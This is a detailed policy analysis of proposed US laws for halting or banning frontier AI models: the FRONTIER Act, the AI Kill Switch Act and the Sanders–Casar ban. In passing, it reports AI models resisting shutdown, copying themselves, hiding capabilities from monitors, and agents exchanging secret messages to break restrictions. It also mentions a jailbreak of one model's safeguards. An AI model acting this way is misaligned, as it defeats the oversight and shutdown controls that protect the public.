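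Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. At the maximum, one continuing violation would cost $3.65 billion a year, more than a quarter of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a tenth of that. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could also be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million per violation. The prison term would probably worry executives more than the fine. A company that thinks a final order is unlawful has to challenge it directly, because it can't raise that defence when the government sues over a violation.

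Section 8 would also be the only legal means for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### How a danger would reach the Secretary

The Secretary can't act on a danger that nobody reports, and only IVOs have a duty to report one to the Secretary. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire an IVO. The yearly auditor of a developer that is large but not very large has no such duty. Incident reports from smaller developers go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but doesn't have to pass them on.

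The emergency power therefore covers every frontier developer, while the compulsory warning system probably covers only a handful. The Secretary could issue orders from the day the act became law but might wait eighteen months or more for the first compulsory referral. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, and very large developers then have to hire one within a year of the first available IVO getting its licence.

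The developer chooses and retains its IVO, so the IVO may go easy on its client. As a partial remedy, the bill provides that an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to record in writing any problems it finds.

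Even a clear referral doesn't oblige the Secretary to act. The bill has IVOs refer dangers "for consideration", but sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a refusal. The twice-yearly reports to Congress cover the orders the Secretary issued, and don't have to list rejected warnings. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that Howard Lutnick, then Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Requiring the Secretary to halt a model whenever an auditor asked would go too far, since auditors make mistakes, but requiring a written answer would take very little work.

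The bill also gives the department no subpoena power. An incident report must include the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary can require more information by regulation but can't compel a company to hand over its logs or compel its engineers to answer questions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's code and weights.

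This criticism is weaker for the largest companies, because the Under Secretary can order a new IVO assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after an incident, and can then ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it. For other developers, officials would mostly depend on what the developer chose to tell them. A provisional order might lead a company to disclose more, since it would have a strong reason to prove its model safe and get the order lifted. But this is a poor way to investigate, because the model would be halted before officials knew whether it needed to be.

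The bill authorises no funding, and the fees it collects from large developers are for running the register. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary's office exists only because of one line in the definitions. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, and the new official would have six months to produce three sets of rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this rule-making authority as "narrow", but the work would still require people who understand frontier models, and they are expensive to hire. Congress could provide the money separately in its yearly spending bills. Until it did, the Secretary would have few experts to advise on when to use this strong legal power.

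### Seven weeks from draft to bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, contained no power to halt a model. The draft, dated 2 June, covered schools, jobs and research as well as frontier AI. Its emergency provisions were mostly notification requirements.

An auditor who concluded that a company's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have had seven days to refer the matter to the Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had signed up for referrals. They could then have sought fines or an injunction making the company comply with the audit rules. The referral duty wouldn't have applied if a model was dangerous even though the company had complied with every rule. The draft didn't define "imminent catastrophic risk."

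The draft would have had the head of CAISI tell Congress by January 2028 which legal powers were missing. The sponsors supplied one themselves seven weeks later, and changed a good deal else:

| | Draft, 2 June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
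| Auditor's referral of an imminent danger | To attorneys general within seven days | To the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Smallest developers covered | More than $50 million in yearly revenue | No minimum revenue |
| Developers that must hire an IVO | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Funding | $100 million a year for three years | None authorised |
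| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Duration of the frontier AI rules | Three years | No end date |

The changes gave officials a halt power and faster warnings, but they also reduced the number of companies that would need an IVO and dropped the dedicated funding for CAISI. CAISI also lost the special hiring powers that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan had listed among the draft's provisions, which would have let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The new definition of catastrophic risk adds help with cyber weapons but requires the harm to come from a single incident.

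With the whistleblower section dropped, an employee could send the Under Secretary a confidential incident report but would have no protection under the act if the employer found out. Dropping the section may matter less than it seems. Bullock had criticised the draft for protecting only people who reported violations of federal law, because most of them work in California, where state law already protected them.

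Between the two texts, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argued that even if the decision was right, the government had improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process. Section 8 addresses most of that complaint by providing for written reasons, a hearing and deadlines.

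He had also asked what would happen under the draft if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The July bill resolves this only for emergencies. In an ordinary case, the company must tell the IVO how it has responded or intends to respond to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate, which the company must include in a report to the Under Secretary. If the IVO finds the response inadequate, the bill contains no express penalty for continuing anyway. The Attorney General could go to court if the company had broken its own published framework, for instance by releasing a model that the framework required it to hold back. This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the contents.

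Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports the bill, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The bill as introduced would make a company report a loss of control within 72 hours and let the Secretary step in if a catastrophe threatened, but it set no standard for containing models.

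## Shutdown orders after an incident: the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use it after an incident. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers a separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act.

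The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want to solve two problems. A company may be unable to carry out a shutdown order, or it may be unwilling to shut down a model that customers are paying for. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says that no law guarantees that companies can stop a model that escapes human control.

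Companies can already switch off their own servers, so the requirement may change little for an ordinary chatbot. It matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By the time anyone notices a problem, an agent may have started jobs on a customer's machines or on other companies' services, and a developer that hasn't planned for this may not know everything it has to stop.

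Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued in the same release that reliable controls would help American companies sell agents for riskier work, much as brakes let cars go faster. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though those voters may not support letting a government department order a shutdown.

### Which companies the bill covers

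The U.S. House of Representatives text applies to a company only if it operates a covered model or a system that incorporates one, offers the model to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could therefore qualify, which is useful because that company may control the machines the model runs on.

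The bill covers models whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. At the chip rents assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 threshold in other bills. If rents halved, it would buy twice as many. The bill refers to the "prevailing" price without fixing a date, so a model that took $150 million of computing could stop being covered when prices fell, though it would be just as dangerous.

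The revenue condition causes a bigger problem for new models. A model released in March 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026. If the $500 million has to come from that model, the company would have no duties for it until 2028, when the model may already have been replaced. If revenue from the company's older models counts, the duties could apply from the day of release. The bill refers to revenue from "such technology", which could support either reading. Counting older models makes more sense, since a company's newest model is usually its most capable.

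The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update the definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary could presumably lower the thresholds as well as raise them, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows only increases and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a vote in Congress. The bill gives CISA no express power to change the definition of an incident, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the agency would also determine which incidents count.

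CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and that CISA would have too much discretion. Both complaints are reasonable, but fixing one makes the other worse, because someone needs discretion to correct poor measures. The bill directs the Secretary to consider what models can do when updating the definitions.

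### What a company must be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the model down. The rule would also require each company to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of an incident, a crime or a breach of the terms of service.

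A pattern of use might be every request for an agent to scan a network for weaknesses. Suspending those requests could stop one kind of attack without affecting millions of other users. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and it isn't obvious how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, makes the more general complaint that lawmakers haven't made clear what a kill switch would shut off.

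While writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework, with measures that match how severe and immediate a risk is. The company might slow the model's output, limit access to it, give it less computing power, disable one capability, such as running code, or suspend the whole model. It could also move the work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Going back to an earlier version might remove the danger with little disruption if the fault first appeared in an update.

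The text only requires the Secretary to consider this framework, although Lieu's office describes the bill as establishing it. A Secretary who considered the framework and rejected it would still comply. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down models, with a deadline of 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due.

A model might resist being switched off. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that locks its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers, and concludes that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about.

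That scenario is a good reason to keep the switch out of the model's reach, for example by letting staff cut the power or network connection by hand, but not much of a reason to have no switch. The bill doesn't expressly require the switch to be independent of the model, or require anyone to test it before an emergency, so a lot would depend on CISA's rule. Even a good switch would not stop a copy already running on somebody else's computers.

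### From an incident to an order

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something that its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

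If a company learns that its agent has been deleting entries from the logs that customers use to monitor it, the company has 15 days to report this concealment, even if nobody has been harmed. That is five times the limit in the FRONTIER Act and a long time for a system of emergency orders. Homeland Security might learn of the incident sooner from a customer, and it could then subpoena documents and testimony.

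After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that the incident occurred, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That could be any of the four shutdown actions, and probably milder ones, since the list is not exclusive. For example, the Secretary might order the company to suspend the agent's access to customers' logs, and to shut the whole model down only if the agent got around the restriction.

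The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system has been doing, which investigators need to work out what went wrong. Because this duty begins only with the order, a company could overwrite useful records in the two weeks before it had to report, unless another law stopped it. The company must also notify users and operators where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The department must verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

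The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the petition is denied. This lets the department reject a petition without explaining why, but the company knows the outcome within a week of the order. The company has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it.

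The bill doesn't require the company to petition the department first. It also doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order during its review, as appeals courts can normally do with an agency's decision. The FRONTIER Act is much stricter about keeping judges out of the early stages:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred |
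| Notice to the company before an order | Normally required | Not required |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Challenge within the department | Request within 10 days; ruling within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; answer within five days |
| Court review | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Petition within 60 days of the order |
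| Modified versions of the model | Included | Not mentioned |
| Subpoena power | None | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |
| Prison | Up to ten years for wilful violations | None |

The most serious flaw in the procedure is that the order has no time limit. The Secretary doesn't have to renew it, state what would end it, or lift it once the danger has passed. If the company repaired its agent three months later, the deadlines for both the petition and the court case would have passed, and the bill provides no other way to apply for release. The company could still ask the department to lift the order, and perhaps sue if it refused unreasonably, but the FRONTIER Act is much better because it sets a 14-day deadline for answering such requests.

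Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that much in 25 days. The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a fine, and must consider its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself. For quicker enforcement, the Secretary can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief even before a violation occurs.

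A clause on minor violations could weaken all of these provisions. The bill doesn't count a violation if a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The sponsors presumably had small mistakes in mind, but a shutdown switch that fails in an emergency is also a technical defect. The clause makes no exception for shutdown orders, though Congress could easily add one.

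### An incident or a credible risk

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". "Credible risk" appears only in the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule. A Secretary might try to use the rule to make companies apply the framework's measures whenever a credible risk appeared. But the bill authorises a rule on what companies must be able to do, so a court might well reject a requirement to act on a credible risk.

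Several supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the sponsors' release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another advocacy group, said it could act when AIs threaten national security. MacKenzie wrote of shutdowns "in the face of catastrophic risks" in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

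Some press reports also described the shutdown power in terms of the danger a model poses. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the department could stop models the government "deems too dangerous", and Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) referred to models that put human life or the economy at risk. Steinhauser was closer to the bill's text when he said the government could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs".

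The difference matters less when the model itself misbehaves, because the bill treats many early warning signs as incidents. The Secretary can act when a model hides an ability from its monitors or obtains its own weights without permission, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

The difference is large when people misuse a model. If a model could teach a terrorist to make a biological weapon, the Secretary might have no incident to act on until at least 10 people had died. In the earlier example of code for attacking power grids, an assessor's discovery would probably not count as an incident, because the bill excludes structured testing. If a customer had got past the safeguards, the Secretary could argue that the model had disobeyed its developer on critical infrastructure, which is one of the bill's examples of loss of control. But the model must also have been pursuing an unintended goal,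 and the company could reply that the model was only doing what the customer wanted.

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind two recent events, but the bill might not have allowed a shutdown order in either case. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, but weak safeguards alone are not a covered incident under the bill.

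In other respects the trigger is very broad. Because the definition of loss of control sets no minimum harm, a literal reading could include a shopping assistant that recommends a rival's products against its operator's wishes. The proportionality requirement would make a full shutdown hard to defend in such a case, but the company would still have to report the incident. This breadth supports CyberScoop's complaint about discretion better than the revenue and computing thresholds do. Adding a minimum level of danger to the definition would help, as long as officials didn't have to wait for deaths before acting.

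### What the definitions leave out

A company that uses a powerful model only internally falls outside the bill, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. It is less clear whether the bill covers the internal models of a company that also sells other models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, and Lieu's office refers to "deployed" models. But the definition of a covered model mentions only the cost of computing. Once a company qualifies through its public models, Homeland Security could argue that the duties extend to its unreleased ones. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by expressly including internal use.

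The bill also exempts anyone who operates or provides a model only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use. Few of them would earn $500 million, so the exemption would make little difference at first. It would matter more if the Secretary later lowered the revenue threshold, because the Secretary can update the definitions but not this exemption. If a wealthy donor paid for a billion-dollar model and gave researchers free access to it, the government could not order a shutdown under this bill, however the model behaved.

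Published weights are a larger gap. To qualify, a company must offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which probably does not include letting people download the weights. A developer that also sold a hosted version could qualify through that version, but an order would stop only the copies it ran itself. The Secretary could also order a large cloud company to stop hosting the model if the company earned $500 million from doing so, but could not order small hosts to stop. The bill mentions how developers release weights only as a factor to consider when updating the definitions.

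Lieu has emphasised models whose weights are not public. He argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. A shutdown order suits those models well because the developer or a known cloud company runs them. But if thieves copied a closed model's weights, the difficulty would be the same as if the weights had been published, and the bill doesn't list theft by people as an incident.

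### Services that depend on a model

A shutdown can itself cause harm. Banks, power companies and water utilities are beginning to rely on AI agents, as CyberScoop warns, and an order could stop all of them at once because of an incident at one customer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) adds that businesses could face sudden interruptions unless they keep a second model ready to take over.

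CyberScoop also calls the required switch a backdoor and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that the National Security Agency designed to give the government guaranteed access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. Under this bill, however, the company would operate the switch, and the government would have no direct connection to it. Companies that host their own models can already cut off service, so the requirement adds less risk than the comparison suggests. A single control that stops everything would still be an attractive target for hackers or a disgruntled employee, and the bill sets no security standard for it.

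A narrow order protects other customers only if the company can tell them apart from the users it must cut off. According to Roll Call, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The bill would help by making companies build in advance the means to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use, though nationality might remain hard to check.

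Otherwise, the bill gives dependent services little protection. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule, but not when issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the seriousness of an incident doesn't determine how much harm a shutdown would do. Suppose a model interferes with a shutdown instruction at a software company while a hospital uses the same model to schedule operations. An order could be proportionate to the interference and still cause many patients to miss their operations.

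The most useful measure would be to move essential services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill lists this only in the framework that the Secretary may decline to adopt, and switching during an emergency would be risky without preparation. Users would learn of an order only once it was in force. CAIP's 2025 draft would have compensated innocent parties, but under this bill a hospital would bear its own losses. Congress could require the Secretary to find out which essential services depend on a model before shutting it down completely, unless there was no time. Hospitals and utilities would still need tested backups, since an ordinary fault can also take a model offline.

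## A pause by default: the Sanders–Casar bill

Under both emergency bills, a developer can continue development until an official finds a danger or determines that an incident has occurred. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would reverse that. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would stop advanced development as soon as it became law, and companies could not resume until they earned permission from officials.

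In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a cruder measure, the moratorium on new data centres. It would limit the supply of computing power but let companies keep training on the machines they already had. The September bill applies to the models themselves, combining a temporary pause on advanced AI with outright bans on superintelligence and on systems that seem to be heading towards it.

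### What the bill would ban

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it outperforms people at mental work in most domains, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition instead has three parts, and a system must meet all of them.

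Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had summarised a broader definition, which covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day they announced it, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. If it did, the earlier wording would have banned Astra on its first day. The later wording covers only models that are better than people at most tasks.

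That still leaves open which people a model is compared with. A model could beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to a specialist at each of them. "Most" domains also has no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as a domain. The other half of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Evaluators would have to infer that from narrower abilities, such as hacking or planning.

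The bill bans some of those narrower abilities too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. From the accounts in Reason and Roll Call, they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
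- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use. This ban is much wider than anything in the emergency bills. The ban on possession would also reach people outside the company who had already downloaded a model's weights, if officials could find their copies. Read literally, it would also require a company to get rid of weights that the AI Kill Switch Act would require it to preserve.

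The sponsors probably don't intend that for every such model. In their summary, the new federal agency supervises the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model while it removed the trait. But some of these traits would be difficult to remove. Training can make a language model deceive people less often, but the model will still be able to write a convincing lie if it can write a convincing story. And much of AI research is programming, so it's hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to speed up that research and still sell the model to programmers.

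### Which of today's models it would catch

The pause has the most clearly defined scope. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the usual US threshold. At the chip rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of that size would cost roughly $11 million, so the pause would stop some well-funded start-ups as well as the largest companies.

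The precursor ban seems to have no such threshold. Applying both rules to some real systems gives very different results:

| System | Training compute | Pause on advanced AI | Ban on precursor traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus, a poker program (2019) | Tiny; about $150 of cloud computing | Outside | It bluffs human players, but could hardly lead to superintelligence |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Inside | Arguable; in a test before release, it lied to a worker about being a robot |
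| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | About 3 × 10^24 | Outside | Arguable; it writes code and can mislead people |
| Leading models of late 2026 | Almost certainly above 10^25 | Inside | Inside, on the sponsors' own description |

The pause applies to development, so a company could presumably keep selling a model it had finished before the bill became law. The precursor ban would prohibit those sales if the model displayed a listed trait. In their release of 23 September, quoted by Reason, the sponsors said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are listed traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would take the leading ones off the market as well as pause development.

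Reason acknowledges that "greatly accelerate" is open to argument. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A court might or might not consider that a great acceleration. But "automate" has no such qualifier, so a model that does any part of the research by itself could arguably meet that criterion.

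The weapons trait is hard to apply to a model that has the capacity to explain how to improve a pathogen but whose safeguards reliably block the answer. Whether such a model "displays" that capacity is debatable. If safeguards count, a company could comply by adding them, but would fall out of compliance whenever somebody found a way past them. Otherwise, no safeguard would make the model legal. Accounts of self-modification also differ, with Stan describing it as a warning sign to watch for and Roll Call as grounds for a ban.

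Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause small, specialised models, but a medical researcher who relies on a leading general-purpose model could well lose access to it.

### What would end the pause

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to the sponsors' first summary, the department would also need processes for reviewing models. The summary gives the job of setting the rules to the department, so Congress would not have to vote again to lift the pause, though it would still have to fund the department. MeriTalk, however, described the pause as lasting until Congress establishes the rules.

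It is unclear when these conditions would be met. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly took over the staff of existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to hire people whom AI companies also want, and new federal rules often take more than a year. Few government departments are ever "fully staffed", which makes that condition a strange test.

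The day before the bill came out, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he or another President hostile to regulation refused to set up the department, the pause would continue, and the companies would be pressing for a regulator. The quickest way out would be to staff the department and write weak rules, because the pause would end once rules existed, even without evidence that the next models were safe.

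Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, along with strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted their statement in the draft of the data-centre bill. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence is stricter because it is permanent and would remain even if scientists agreed the work was safe. Their pause on everything below that level would be easier to end than the scientists' prohibition.

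### Permission to resume

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware. A federal charter, like a national bank's, would presumably make it easier for the federal government to set conditions on the whole company and to put it out of business.

The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get "final approval" before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. The word "final" suggests that officials would judge the plan too, but requiring a company to submit a plan is weaker than requiring it to wait for an answer. The difference matters for risks before release, such as theft and internal use, though the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. A board of AI experts would give the department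 independent scientific and technical advice.

People who broke the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Officials might find that too drastic to use against a company like Google, which does much besides AI.

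The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out. In criminal law, recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who wilfully break an order they have already received. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an executive might have to guess before a training run whether the model would be able to deceive people. Developers can't predict that reliably, and most of them know it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against any large run. The sponsors may be content with that, but the penalties make the bill's definitions more important, because people could go to prison for misjudging what those definitions cover.

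### The companies' own warnings

The sponsors rest much of their case on AI companies' own statements. In their announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalled that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their models became too dangerous to operate without better safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors argue that models have reached that point. They cite an episode, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break its restrictions.

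A company could answer that it fixed the problem and that its conditions for halting were never met. But the company would be judging its own case with billions of dollars at stake, which is the sponsors' best argument for taking the decision away from it. Some employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff also endorsed the bill.

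The heads of the companies have been more guarded. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. The Sanders–Casar bill would meet only part of Hassabis's condition, because it would bind every American company, so that none would fall behind another by being careful, but would not bind anyone in China.

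### Pausing without China

One argument against a domestic pause is that if the United States stops and China doesn't, the United States gives up its lead without becoming safer, because the dangerous system will be built anyway. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was well ahead. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

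That is a good reason to make a pause compulsory, but it doesn't address AI development in China. A drug company can't sell an untested medicine in the United States just because a foreign rival is selling one abroad. But the foreign medicine doesn't threaten Americans who never take it, while a superintelligent system built in China might threaten them whether or not they use it.

Sanders addressed the objection more directly. He told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison doesn't quite support his bill, because Reagan didn't disarm first. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 and gave them up only under the 1987 treaty, which came with inspections. A better precedent might be President Kennedy's announcement in June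 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too. The test ban treaty followed within two months. But Kennedy's pause was conditional, and other countries could see whether he kept to it, while the Sanders–Casar pause doesn't depend on what China does.

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary adds allied coordination and export controls. Denying China advanced chips could slow its developers while American ones waited. The United States would lose its lead only if the pause lasted longer than that lead, which could easily happen because the pause has no end date. The sponsors can also reply that being first to build superintelligence is worthless if nobody can control it. That argument holds if they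 are right about superintelligence, but it is less persuasive for models just above 10^25 operations, which have military and commercial value and which people have used for years.

An agreement would need a way to check that both sides complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and track AI chips to verify compliance. Scher judges that the proposal was technically sufficient when it was published, but that the political will was missing and advances in AI could make it less effective. Supporters of a pause therefore also have a reason to avoid delay. Campaigners are also seeking bans in individual countries. Pinsent Masons reports a parallel effort in Britain and says that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere.

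Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". His other positions suggest what he would prefer. He supports the AI Kill Switch Act, and three weeks before the Sanders–Casar bill came out he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Such a deal would bind both countries at once, while a shutdown order under the Act would leave every other model running. Neither would help much if people could not recover from the first serious incident, which is the possibility that worries Sanders.

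In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract Republicans. This bill would avoid most of the arguments about deception and weapons, but his existing bill gives drafters little to work from. Reason found that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Drafters would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a model to fix a training script is breaking the law, or only a company that lets the model run the whole project.

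## The case against a new power to halt models

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Opponents of a new halt power see that order as a sign of how officials would use one. They include libertarians who dislike licences of any kind and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which says the administration's testing programme is now "voluntary" in name only. A few of the opponents' objections would rule out every halt power, but most of the others concern clauses that Congress could rewrite.

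### Prior restraint

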